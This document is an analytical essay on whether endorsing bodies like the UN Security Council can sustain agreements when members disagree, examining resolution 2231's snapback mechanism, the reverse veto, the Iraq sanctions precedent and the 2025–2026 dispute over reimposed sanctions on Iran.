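# Whether multilateral bodies that endorse international agreements can sustain them when members disagree

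## What an endorsing body does, and what it means for an agreement to be in force

Since 28 September 2025 the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have disagreed about whether a set of binding UN sanctions on Iran exists. France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold that six older resolutions came back into effect that night, bringing with them an arms embargo, a ban on uranium enrichment, and travel bans and asset freezes on dozens of Iranian people and organisations. Russia and China hold that nothing came back. "We'll be living in two parallel realities", Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told journalists on 1 October, as Massoud reported in *Russia rejects return of UN sanctions on Iran*. In June 2026 the permanent members still "remained split", in the words of the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight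 Vacuum*. Iran sides with Russia and China. According to the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, it wrote to the Secretary-General on 2 December 2026 that every measure and mandate under the 2015 settlement had lapsed. (Accounts give both 27 and 28 September for the disputed return because it fell due at 8 p.m. in New York, which is midnight Greenwich time, as Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) explained.)

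The dispute over Iran raises the general question of what sustains an agreement when powerful members of the body that endorsed it disagree. States that reach an agreement often ask a standing body to approve it, and sometimes to supervise it or attach penalties to it. The body draws much of its authority from its powerful members, who may later disagree about the agreement or about something else. Designers of treaties on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, face the same question because their proposals also rely on a council of rival powers to keep limits in place.

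The agreement behind the Iran dispute is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA, which Iran concluded in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close monitoring in exchange for the lifting of UN, EU and US sanctions. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the American ambassador, Samantha Power, said Iran would give up two thirds of its centrifuges and 98 per cent of its enriched uranium. The United States kept separate sanctions over terrorism and human rights.

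### Endorsing, guaranteeing and running an agreement

Everyday speech has one word, "backing", for three quite different jobs.

An endorsing body here means a standing body that approves an agreement without being a party to it, and that may attach binding measures to it. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) in resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015. The Council as such had not negotiated the text and did not become a party to it. But all five permanent members were participants in the deal, so any serious disagreement among the participants would also arise in the Council.

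A guarantor is a state that not only approves of an agreement or a state of affairs but also promises to use its own strength to uphold it against breach. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom promised by treaty to uphold its independence and the basic articles of its constitution.

A treaty council is a decision-making body that a treaty creates from some or all of its parties. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention has an Executive Council of 41 member states, which oversees the convention's day-to-day operation and considers suspected breaches.

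A dissenting member does different damage in each of these roles. An endorsing body can approve an agreement and then do nothing for ten years without harming it, if nothing in the agreement requires another vote. A guarantor that refuses to act withdraws its own contribution and leaves the other guarantors to decide whether to continue without it. Disagreement disrupts routine work soonest in a treaty council, because budgets, inspections and findings of non-compliance may all need the council's approval.

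Real arrangements mix the jobs. The JCPOA had its own council, the Joint Commission, where the participants reviewed proposed nuclear sales to Iran and sent recommendations to the Security Council. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already checked Iran's nuclear material under a separate agreement, carried out the inspections.

### From a promise to a legal duty

A treaty is an agreement between states that is governed by international law. Once in force, it binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. This is the central rule of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A party that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, for which the others can demand redress, and if the breach is serious enough, they may suspend the treaty in whole or in part. A political commitment can be as long as a treaty and contain equally exact numbers, but it creates no legal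 duty. Breaking it damages trust and may provoke retaliation, but it is not a legal wrong. Governments often still prefer political commitments because they are quicker to conclude, may spare them a domestic fight over ratification, and are easy to leave.

Lawyers and governments usually treat the JCPOA as a political commitment. Its text says the participants "have decided upon" a plan containing "reciprocal commitments", whereas parties to a treaty normally "agree" and "undertake". Leaving it was therefore simple. In May 2018 President Trump issued a memorandum stating that the United States would no longer participate and would reimpose its sanctions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) recounts.

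A Security Council resolution can create the legal duty that such an agreement lacks. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, UN members agree "to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". This duty does not cover what the Council only recommends, urges or encourages. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII, which covers threats to the peace. Under that chapter, the Council determines that a threat exists (Article 39) and may then decide on measures short of armed force (Article 41), such as cutting off trade, transport or communications. Such a decision binds every UN member, including states that took no part in the agreement and may dislike it.

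The legal force of each paragraph in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) depends on its verb. In paragraph 1 the Council "endorses" the JCPOA and "urges" its full implementation, which expresses approval but creates no legal duty. The legal duties come in later paragraphs, where the Council "decides, acting under Article 41". Under paragraph 7, the old sanctions resolutions ended once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps, and a shorter list of restrictions replaced them. The list came from a statement annexed to the resolution, which the six powers and the European Union had issued without Iran, but the duty to comply fell on "all States".

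Even paragraph 7 uses stronger wording for some items on the list than for others. States "shall comply" with some and "are called upon to comply" with others, including an appeal to Iran to avoid activity involving ballistic missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons. The snapback clause, which restores the earlier sanctions unless the Council votes otherwise within 30 days, is also a Council decision under Article 41.

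The Council made the sanctions side of the agreement binding: the lifting of sanctions, the remaining restrictions and the procedure for reimposing the lifted measures. It only urged implementation of most of Iran's nuclear limits and most of what the other participants had promised Iran. New Zealand's foreign minister, Murray McCully, who presided over the vote, therefore went further than the wording supports when he told the Council that the resolution gave the agreement international legal force and extended its obligations to the wider UN membership. The preamble includes a reminder that members must carry out the Council's decisions under Article 25, but this does not determine which paragraphs are decisions.

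Whether the JCPOA's promises became law in 2015 determines whether the United States broke a legal duty or only its word when it withdrew in 2018. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, Russia's representative accused the Western states in March 2026 of "chronic violations" of both the resolution and the deal.

### Nine votes and five vetoes

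The Security Council can generally change a decision only by making another one, so its voting rules matter long after an endorsement. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. An amendment to the United Nations Charter that took effect in August 1965 raised the membership from eleven to fifteen and the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, but left the permanent members' veto unchanged.

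Under Article 27, any nine votes are enough to decide a procedural matter. On everything else, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", and that phrase is the source of the veto. Read literally, it would require all five to vote yes, but in practice a permanent member can abstain and let a resolution through. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) also describes the rule as one in which only a vote against blocks a resolution.

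Two Council votes in 2026 had the same tally but different outcomes, because one was on procedure and the other on substance. On 9 June Russia objected to holding a meeting on the Iran sanctions and asked for a vote. Eleven members wanted the meeting, Russia and China opposed it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The agenda is a procedural matter, which no member can veto, so the meeting went ahead. (The same thing had happened in March, with the same tally, and it happened again on 27 October, as Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) records.) On 17 September the Council voted on an American draft to extend the mandate of the Iran panel of experts, independent investigators who report sanctions violations. Eleven members voted in favour, two voted against and two abstained (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). The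 draft failed because it was a substantive matter, which Russia and China could veto.

A proposal can also fail without a veto, because it needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes. Any seven members, permanent or not, can therefore block a proposal by withholding their support. On 26 September 2025, Russia and China proposed delaying the return of the sanctions by six months, and only four members voted in favour.

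Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council acts under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, but not when it acts under Chapter VII. A permanent member may therefore vote on sanctions that restrict its own trade and veto the monitoring of its own compliance.

The result on Iran is deadlock, meaning that the voting rule lets no side obtain the decision it wants. Russia and China have fallen far short of the nine votes their position needs, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States have enough votes for theirs but are blocked by the Russian and Chinese vetoes.

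### Valid, administered, obeyed

Someone who asks whether an agreement is still "in force" may want to know whether it is legally binding (valid), whether a working organ runs it (administered), or whether states follow it in practice (obeyed). The organ that administers an agreement keeps the lists, handles exemptions, sends out inspectors and answers letters.

In a hypothetical case, four countries around a lake sign a treaty that bans fine-meshed nets for ten years, and they open an office with six inspectors.

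If the ten years run out and the four governments forget to renew the treaty, the ban on fine nets is no longer valid. The inspectors, however, have contracts until spring and keep patrolling, and the crews fish as they did before because they now own only wide-meshed nets. If the treaty has years to run but the governments cannot agree on a budget, the office closes and nobody administers the ban. It remains valid, and the crews comply because anyone on the shore can see which nets their neighbours have hung up to dry. If the treaty and the office are both in order but the fleets of all four countries use fine nets at night, the ban is valid and well administered, with accurate monthly reports from the inspectors, but the crews are breaking it and the fish are disappearing.

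These failures can spread. With the office gone, a crew cannot check rumours about the far shore, and after a few bad seasons it may start cheating too rather than be the last one fishing honestly. But this takes time, and how much depends on things the treaty does not control, such as how visible the nets are.

In discussing the sanctions on Iran, British officials distinguish these senses without using the labels. In a speech to the General Assembly on 1 October 2026, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, the UK ambassador called the sanctions "fully in force" and binding on every member state, but said that the panel of experts would no longer operate. In the UK's view, the sanctions are therefore valid but at best half administered. The sanctions committee, which consists of the Council's fifteen members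 and acts by consensus, had no chair in March 2026, and the UK government called for one again six months later in *A negotiated settlement is the only long term solution*. The UN Secretariat has restored the committee's website and the sanctions list.

There is less evidence about obedience, and much of it comes from interested parties. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said his government had information about Russian deliveries of fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025. If the deliveries took place, Russia either broke an embargo or made a lawful sale, depending on which side is right about the law. The panel would have been responsible for investigating such claims.

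An agreement can hold in all three senses without solving the problem behind it. The Congressional Research Service notes that UN and other sanctions slowed Iran's nuclear programme before 2015, but Iran kept improving its ability to produce fissile material. An endorsing body sustains an agreement to the extent that the agreement stays valid, administered and obeyed, and a body that manages only one or two of these has sustained it in part. No single test is enough. If validity were the only test, the two camps in the Council would reach opposite conclusions about Iran, and if obedience were the only test, the Council would get credit for restraint that states might have shown without it.

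## Which outcome holds when the members cannot agree

The default outcome is what holds if a council decides nothing. An embargo might continue or lapse, for example, and inspectors might keep their mandate or go home. When the members deadlock, the default holds even if most of them want something else.

When members disagree, the outcome depends on what happens if no resolution passes. Suppose that twelve of the Security Council's fifteen members want an arms embargo on some country, two are undecided, and one permanent member opposes it. If no embargo exists, the twelve need a resolution to create one. The opponent vetoes it, and the country keeps buying weapons. If the Council imposed an embargo years ago without an end date, the opponent needs a resolution to lift it. It can get at most three votes, so the embargo stays. If the old embargo had a term of twelve months, the twelve need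 a resolution to renew it, and the embargo lapses after the opponent's veto.

| Kind of measure | If the Council decides nothing | What one permanent member can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| New measure (needs consent to begin) | There is no measure | Stop it from beginning |
| Open-ended measure (needs consent to end) | The measure continues | Keep it in place |
| Time-limited measure (needs consent to continue) | The measure ends on its date | Bring it to an end |

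A permanent member needs no allies for any of this, whereas elected members can do it only in a group of seven.

The majority still has some influence. A government that blocks a popular resolution damages its reputation, and since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after every veto. But a state suffers this damage only when it votes against a draft in public. A state that wants to keep an open-ended measure rarely has to cast such a vote, because the other members can predict the result and seldom put forward a draft that is certain to fail.

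### Iraq and the reverse veto

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo on Iraq in resolution 661, with no end date. In April 1991, after the war, resolution 687 set out the weapons that Iraq had to give up. The ban on buying Iraqi oil and other exports was to end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done so, but any permanent member could veto that decision. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that he did not want the sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. Resolution 687 contained no such condition, but the United States could impose it in practice by vetoing any decision to end the ban.

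By the mid-1990s France and Russia were arguing for easing the embargo on Iraq, and the United States and the United Kingdom opposed the change. The embargo on civilian trade lasted until May 2003, when the Council lifted it in resolution 1483. By then American and British forces had invaded Iraq and overthrown its government.

David Caron, an American professor of international law, analysed this pattern in 1993 and called it the reverse veto. A permanent member ordinarily uses its veto to keep the Council from starting something, but here it uses the veto to keep the Council from stopping. More generally, a reverse veto is a rule under which a measure takes effect or continues unless the body votes to stop it, so that one veto-holder can prevent it from ending. Caron treated this as a problem of legitimacy, because the states that voted for the embargo in 1990 had agreed on a response to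 an invasion but had in effect let the most determined permanent member decide when the response would end.

The Iraq case shows that a permanent member had this power, but it is weaker evidence that the power blocked what a majority wanted. The Council never formally voted on lifting the whole embargo, so nobody knows how many members would have supported doing so in a given year. Iraq also obstructed the weapons inspectors for long periods, which gave other members their own reasons to keep the sanctions.

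Caron proposed that a resolution imposing a measure should also state how the Council could later end it, for example by a stated number of votes with no veto. Such a clause would not change the voting rule in Article 27 of the Charter, which a resolution cannot amend. It would make the measure end when a certain event occurs, in this case a count of votes, and the permanent members would have accepted that condition when they let the original resolution pass.

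A time limit is a simpler solution, and the Council has used it often. Its arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea in May 2000 ran for twelve months and then lapsed. But with a time limit, any permanent member friendly to the target can end the measure by vetoing its renewal, and the target knows how long it has to wait. Iraq was subject to both arrangements at once. The embargo was open-ended, while the permission to sell oil for food and medicine, which the Council granted in 1995, ran in phases of 180 days. A single permanent member could therefore keep the embargo in place by vetoing its removal, or end the humanitarian exception by vetoing its renewal.

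### What resolution 2231 provides

In 2015 the Western governments wanted to be able to restore sanctions on Iran if it broke its promises. If the Council had simply ended the sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed a new measure to restore them. Resolution 2231 dealt with this through a voting clause that created a reverse veto, whereas Caron had wanted to use such a clause to curb one. According to the United Nations, the British ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, told the Council on the day of the vote that it had needed "a novel working method" to keep its oversight of the issue.

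Under paragraph 11 of the UN Security Council's resolution, the procedure starts when a "JCPOA participant State" notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of commitments under the deal. Paragraph 10 lists eight participants, and all of them except the European Union are states, so seven governments may notify the Council. The notifying state needs no finding by the IAEA and no agreement from the other participants.

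The inclusion of Iran and the United States on that list causes problems. Iran may complain to the Council about the others, but the only automatic result would be the return of sanctions on Iran, so its usable remedy under the JCPOA was to stop performing its own commitments. The United States is named although it left the deal in 2018. When it tried to start the procedure in August 2020, the remaining participants and the Council's President replied that it no longer had the right to, and the Secretary-General took no steps to restore the sanctions, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

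Within 30 days of a notification, the Council "shall vote" on a draft resolution that would keep the old sanctions terminated. Any member may submit the draft. If none has done so after ten days, the President of the Council, an office that rotates monthly among the members, must submit it and put it to the vote. Members therefore cannot avoid a vote by leaving the draft off the agenda. Under paragraph 12, the sanctions return if the Council "does not adopt" the draft, whether the vote fails or never takes place.

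The wording of the draft matters more than anything else in the procedure, because the Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, not on whether to restore sanctions. Relief stands without further votes until a notification, then ends after 30 days unless the draft to continue it receives nine votes and no veto.

If the draft fails, six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again "in the same manner as they applied before", from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day. Of the seven resolutions the Council had terminated, only resolution 2224, which had extended the mandate of the panel of experts, does not return. The special procedure for approving nuclear sales to Iran ends at the same moment. Contracts that companies signed beforehand keep some protection if the business was consistent with the JCPOA and with the old and new resolutions. Certain projects under the JCPOA,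 such as the rebuilding of the Arak reactor, also keep some protection.

There are three ways to stop the return within the 30 days. The Council can adopt the draft that continues relief. It can "decide otherwise", for instance by postponing the deadline, which again takes nine votes and no veto. Or the state that started the procedure with its notification can stop it alone by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved, and relief then continues without a vote.

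The drafters also used this technique in the opposite direction. Under paragraph 16, if the Joint Commission of the JCPOA's participants recommended approving a nuclear sale to Iran, the Council was deemed to have approved it unless it adopted a resolution rejecting the sale within five working days. One permanent member could therefore have vetoed the rejection even if the other fourteen members supported it.

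Finally, paragraph 8 ends the whole resolution ten years after the JCPOA's "Adoption Day". From then on, the old sanctions can no longer return and the Council stops considering Iran's nuclear programme. Adoption Day was 18 October 2015, 90 days after the Council's endorsement, so the resolution was due to end on 18 October 2025. The UN's 2015 press summary loosely gave the term as ten years from the resolution's adoption, which would have ended it on 20 July 2025, more than five weeks before the E3 (France, Germany and the United Kingdom) made their notification. Paragraph 9 cancels the end date if the old sanctions "have been applied" under paragraph 12.

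### How long the whole procedure takes

The JCPOA has its own procedure for complaints, in its paragraphs 36 and 37, which comes before any notification to the Council.

| Step | Time | How far it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission considers the complaint | 15 days | Extendable by consensus |
| Foreign ministers consider it | 15 days | Optional; extendable by consensus |
| Advisory Board of three gives an opinion | 15 days | Optional; may run alongside the ministers or replace them; not binding |
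| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | Up to 5 days | No extension mentioned |
| Security Council, after notification | 30 days | The Council may decide otherwise, or the complainant may report the issue resolved |

Taken one after another, these steps last 80 days. But the ministers and the Advisory Board can work at the same time, and the JCPOA describes the stages before the last five days as a "30-day process". On that reading, the JCPOA steps take 35 days and the whole procedure takes 65. If nobody asks for the ministers or the board, the complaint could arguably reach the Council after the first 15 days, making the total 45, although this fits the phrase "30-day process" less well. The accused state can prevent the 45-day version by using its own right to ask for the Advisory Board.

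Extending the JCPOA's dispute process requires consensus, so an accused state cannot stall if its accuser objects. If all members agree, an extension can last indefinitely, according to a guide by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation. The JCPOA limits neither the number of extensions nor their length. *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020), published on Kluwer Arbitration Blog, identifies the agreement's reference to good faith as the only check on abuse.

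The participants soon used this freedom. The E3 started the procedure on 14 January 2020 in response to Iranian violations. On 23 January the participants extended the time for discussion, and on 4 February they extended it indefinitely, according to a chronology by Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. Sedehi notes in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, a legal analysis of the dispute, that the later steps never followed. Paragraph 36 has no rule for closing an extension that has no end date, so it is unclear whether a complaint from 2020 was still pending five years later or had lapsed.

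If the JCPOA steps were a condition of a valid notification, and the complaint of 2020 did not meet it, the E3 were too late. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, so the 30 days ran out on 27 September, three weeks before the resolution was due to end on 18 October. If they had been obliged to begin the 35-day JCPOA procedure afresh on 28 August, they could have notified the Council on 2 October, and the sanctions would have returned after 1 November, when the resolution would already have ended. For the sanctions to return clearly before 18 October, the E3 would have had to begin a fresh procedure by about 12 August.

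### The votes of September 2025

On 19 September, the twenty-second day of the clock, the Council voted on the draft that would have continued relief. The Republic of Korea had submitted the draft because it held the presidency that month. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour. The three Western permanent members and six elected members (Denmark, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Somalia) voted against. Guyana and the Republic of Korea abstained, as Mishra reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*.

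The draft received four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had held a veto. Because three permanent members opposed it, it would also have failed if all twelve other members had voted for relief.

Suppose, as the extreme case, that the Council had voted fourteen to one to continue relief, with only France against. The draft would have had five votes more than it needed, but it would still have failed because France is a permanent member and has a veto. Under paragraph 12, the six resolutions would then have applied again. If Denmark, which has no veto, had cast the only vote against, relief would have continued.

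Once any participant had made a valid notification, sanctions relief could survive only if no permanent member of the Security Council vetoed the draft resolution to continue it. The United States had left the agreement in 2018 but could still cast a veto. Germany could start the procedure, but it had no Council seat in 2025 and would have needed other members to vote the draft down.

The same division among members would have produced the opposite result under the ordinary rule. Nine members opposed continuing the relief, which would have been just enough votes for a resolution imposing new sanctions, but Russia and China would have vetoed it and Iran would have remained free of UN sanctions. This assumes that the nine would also have voted for new sanctions, which is not certain. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions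 Relief*, Slovenia's delegate explained his vote as a message that "a reset is urgently needed". Members who know a draft will fail can use their votes to make a statement, so the tally becomes a poor measure of what they want.

The draft of 19 September also allowed only two outcomes. The British ambassador objected that adopting it would have permanently terminated the six resolutions. Members that wanted a few more months for talks could not vote for that option that day. China and Russia proposed such a delay on 26 September. Their draft would have moved the end date of resolution 2231 from 18 October 2025 to 18 April 2026, with a possible further extension, and encouraged Iran and the IAEA to continue their contacts. Every member voted as it had the week before, so the tally was again four to nine with two abstentions.

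Several members rejected this particular delay but not the idea of a delay. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Slovenia's delegate asked for an extension with precisely defined conditions, and Sierra Leone's regretted the lack of concrete steps with dates. The E3 had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. A conditional extension might have won more votes than either draft, but the Council never voted on one.

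The default outcome influenced these talks as well as the votes. After 19 September the two sides had eight days left to agree on a delay, according to Reuters' *UNSC decides not to lift Iran sanctions* (2025). The sanctions would return if the E3 simply waited, so Iran needed a deal within that time. France demanded, among other things, to know the location of some 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, and called this minimal. Iran pointed to the inspections agreement it had signed with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. The E3 had the stronger bargaining position but did not get the concessions they had asked for.

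After the second vote, the British representative said that UN sanctions would return that weekend and that every member state had to comply. The Russian representative said that there would be no snapback, and that resolution 2231 would end on 18 October because the Council had failed to extend it. Both accepted that the Council had decided nothing, but they disagreed about which outcome applied by default.

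### Whether a reverse veto ends deadlock

The clause did remove one obstacle, because the Council no longer had to decide whether Iran had breached the deal. On 19 September, Iran's representative told the Council that it had not, while France's representative said that Iran had exceeded all of the deal's limits. Under the ordinary rule, the Council would have had to settle this question by a vote before it could act, and Russia and China could have blocked it. Under resolution 2231, a participant's stated belief that there had been a breach was enough to start the countdown to restoring sanctions. This also made the deal easier to accept in 2015, because a government that fears it can never restore sanctions has good reason not to lift them.

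But the procedure still needs a valid trigger, and the members disagreed about whether it had one. The British ambassador held that a notification was "all that is required", and paragraph 11 of the resolution supports her. Russia, China and Iran replied that the E3 had skipped the JCPOA's own steps and broken their own commitments. They could point to paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, under which a notification comes with a description of the complainant's "good-faith efforts" to exhaust those steps. The Council had annexed the JCPOA to the resolution, but paragraph 10 of the resolution only "encouraged" the participants to use the JCPOA's procedures. The two documents describe the notification differently, and each side relies on the one that supports its position.

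The disagreement over the trigger also led to disagreement over whether resolution 2231 ended on 18 October, as scheduled. The resolution ends on that date unless the old sanctions "have been applied" under paragraph 12. Governments that consider the trigger valid conclude that the sanctions were applied on 28 September, so the resolution did not end on 18 October. Those that consider it invalid conclude that the sanctions were never applied, so the resolution ended on schedule, along with its snapback clause. The disagreement became more serious because the two camps, which already differed over whether some sanctions were back, now also differed over whether the resolution still existed and whether Iran's nuclear programme was still on the Council's agenda.

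The reverse veto has drawbacks even when nobody disputes the trigger. It deals with deadlock only once, because the sanctions that return have no end date and Iran would need nine votes and the consent of all five permanent members to have them lifted. Iraq was in the same position after 1991. The clause also restores all the provisions of the six resolutions together, whether Iran has exceeded a stockpile limit by a few kilograms or expelled the inspectors, so a complainant that wants to answer a small breach must either overreact or do nothing.

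The snapback clause also protects the sanctions rather than the agreement. Paragraph 13 records Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. The threat of snapback may keep Iran in the deal, but carrying it out takes away the sanctions relief Iran received for accepting the limits.

### What better drafting could have changed

Defenders of the reverse veto can fairly reply that no rule prevents every such dispute, because any automatic procedure starts when some condition is met, and somebody can always deny that it was. Requiring the Council to vote on whether a trigger was valid would restore the ordinary veto, and removing all conditions would let a single participant wreck the agreement for unrelated reasons. On this view, resolution 2231 should be judged by how much it left open to dispute, and its drafters could have left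 less.

The most useful change would have been a sentence in paragraph 11 about the JCPOA's dispute steps. It could have said that a notification is valid whether or not the complainant has completed those steps, or that it has no effect until the chair of the Joint Commission certifies that they are complete. Either version would have removed the main textual argument of 2025, but such a sentence might have been hard to agree on. Vitaly Churkin, then Russia's ambassador, praised the "reliable filters" for disagreements when he voted for the resolution, and he might not have supported one that let any participant bypass them.

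A definition of "participant" would have helped with the 2020 attempt, because the resolution lists the participants by name but does not provide for one that withdraws. A clause ending a state's right to notify once it announces its withdrawal would have covered that case.

The drafters could also have tied the return of sanctions to an event that is easier to check, such as a report from the IAEA. They did this for the lifting of sanctions, which took effect in January 2016 on the day the agency's report on Iran's first steps arrived. But requiring a report for the sanctions' return would put the agency's staff under heavy pressure from both sides, and a state could make the report impossible to write by keeping inspectors out. The clause would need a further default for that case, for example that a refusal of access counts as a breach after a fixed number of days.

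The simplest way to fix the end date is to pause the ten-year period while a complaint is pending. The JCPOA steps could then be completed without the complainant running out of time, and the accused state would gain nothing by delaying. The pause would need a limit, or a complaint like the one made in 2020 could keep the resolution in force indefinitely. If a complaint had to go to the Council or lapse after, say, 90 days, it would have been clear in 2025 whether the 2020 complaint still counted.

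None of these clauses would have ruled out the defence that the E3 had broken their own commitments. A drafter can expressly exclude that defence, but a state that expects to be accused has little reason to accept a procedure that its accusers can use however badly they have broken the agreement themselves.

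## The dispute over whether UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025

Iran, Russia and China begin their account of the dispute in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear deal (JCPOA), while the E3 begin theirs in 2019, when Iran started to exceed the deal's limits.

### From the American withdrawal to the claimed return

President Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA on 8 May 2018. Two days later Iran complained under the deal's dispute procedure, as the Iranian Mission to the UN (2025) recounted in a letter to the Secretary-General. The remaining participants met on 25 May, and their foreign ministers met on 6 July and made eleven promises meant to make up for the American withdrawal. By 5 November the United States had reimposed all the sanctions it had lifted. On 8 May 2019 Iran began to stop meeting its own commitments, a few at a time.

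The E3 (2025) wrote in a letter of 8 August that by May 2025 Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the JCPOA limit. The stock included over 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, whereas the deal allowed enrichment only up to 3.67 per cent. In February 2021 Iran had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access.

In January 2020 the E3 opened the JCPOA's dispute procedure against Iran. In August the United States tried to trigger snapback itself and failed, and in February 2021 the Biden administration reversed the American position. Talks on reviving the deal broke down in 2022. On 18 October 2023, which the JCPOA calls Transition Day, the E3 and the European Union kept sanctions they had promised to lift by then. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites.

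In July 2025 the E3 offered to extend resolution 2231 on conditions. Iran did not accept, and on 27 August it wrote that the resolution had to expire on schedule. The E3 notified the Security Council the next day. By then China and Russia had proposed their own six-month extension, according to *Iran* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

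The Council adopted neither of the drafts that would have stopped the process. The E3 and the United States therefore consider six resolutions to have been back in force since 28 September. China, Iran and Russia declared in their *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025) that resolution 2231 had ended that day, and with it the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.

### The case that the sanctions returned

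The E3 and American argument has four premises:

1. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were JCPOA participant states on 28 August 2025.
2. On that day they notified the Council that they believed Iran to be in significant non-performance of its commitments.
3. Thirty days passed, and the Council adopted no resolution to continue sanctions relief.
4. Under paragraph 12 of resolution 2231, the earlier resolutions then apply again.

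Therefore the earlier resolutions have applied since 28 September 2025.

Nobody disputes the third premise, and the fourth restates the rule. The argument depends on the first two and on their assumption that a letter in which a participant states the required belief is a notification, whatever the participant did or failed to do beforehand. UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026) records that Russia denied this in June 2026. Russia held that the E3's letter was not a notification within the meaning of the resolution, so the vote of 19 September had no legal consequences.

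In their notification, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), the E3 governments wrote that each was "acting individually in our national capacity". On that basis there were three notifications, and an opponent has to defeat all three, because one valid notification is enough. The letter also omits one of the six resolutions, resolution 1835 of 2008. This slip probably changes nothing, because paragraph 12, not the E3's list, brings the resolutions back, and resolution 1835 had imposed no sanctions of its own.

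In September, Security Council members voted on whether to continue sanctions relief and whether to extend the resolution, but not on whether the notification was valid. Both sides have since read more into those votes than they support. In October, a letter from the Iranian Mission to the UN claimed that the votes showed the "absence of consensus" about the notification. The E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) argued that the nine votes against continued relief showed that a majority considered Iran a threat that required sanctions.

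### Whether the E3 had to complete the dispute procedure first

The objection with the most support in the documents is that the E3 skipped the JCPOA's own procedure. Russia set it out in the Russian Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 11 August 2025* (2025), and China in the Chinese Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 19 August 2025* (2025):

1. The Council endorsed the JCPOA and annexed it to resolution 2231, which made it an inseparable and legally binding part of the resolution.
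2. Under paragraphs 36 and 37 of the JCPOA, a participant may notify the Council only after completing the dispute procedure.
3. The E3 did not complete it.

Therefore the E3's letter was not a notification under paragraph 11 of the resolution, and the 30 days never began.

The first premise, that the resolution made the whole JCPOA binding, is stronger than the argument needs and stronger than the verbs "endorses" and "urges" can support. It is also awkward for Iran, because the limits on enrichment would be binding too, and Iran would need a legal excuse for every one it exceeded.

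Sedehi makes a narrower and stronger version of the argument. He argues that paragraph 11 has to be read together with the JCPOA because the Council annexed it to the resolution. This requires only that the annex help explain what the Council meant by a notification, not that the JCPOA be binding. That is plausible, since nobody could apply the words "JCPOA participant State" without the JCPOA.

The E3 can best reply by disputing the second premise. The resolution only encourages use of the dispute procedure. Under paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, a complainant is to describe its good-faith efforts, which may fall short of completing the procedure. The E3 worded their letter of 8 August accordingly, claiming "good faith efforts to exhaust this process" but not that they had completed it.

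### What the E3 say the 2020 procedure achieved

The two sides disagree about the facts behind the third premise. The E3 wrote in their notification that they had referred Iran's conduct to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020. Josep Borrell, then the EU foreign policy chief and the Commission's coordinator, publicly acknowledged the referral the same day. The participants agreed they needed more time. On 26 February the Commission met "as a follow-up" to Borrell's January statement and recorded "serious concerns" about Iran's nuclear commitments.

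The E3 asked for a meeting of ministers in June 2020. The Commission met again on 1 September and 16 December, and the ministers met on 21 December. Full negotiations followed in 2021 and 2022, and the coordinator proposed compromise texts in March and August 2022. According to the E3, Iran rejected both. The E3 also counted seven rounds of talks with Iran in the year before the notification. On this account, the 2020 complaint led to years of discussion with Iran, rather than the weeks the JCPOA provided for, but did not bring Iran back within the limits.

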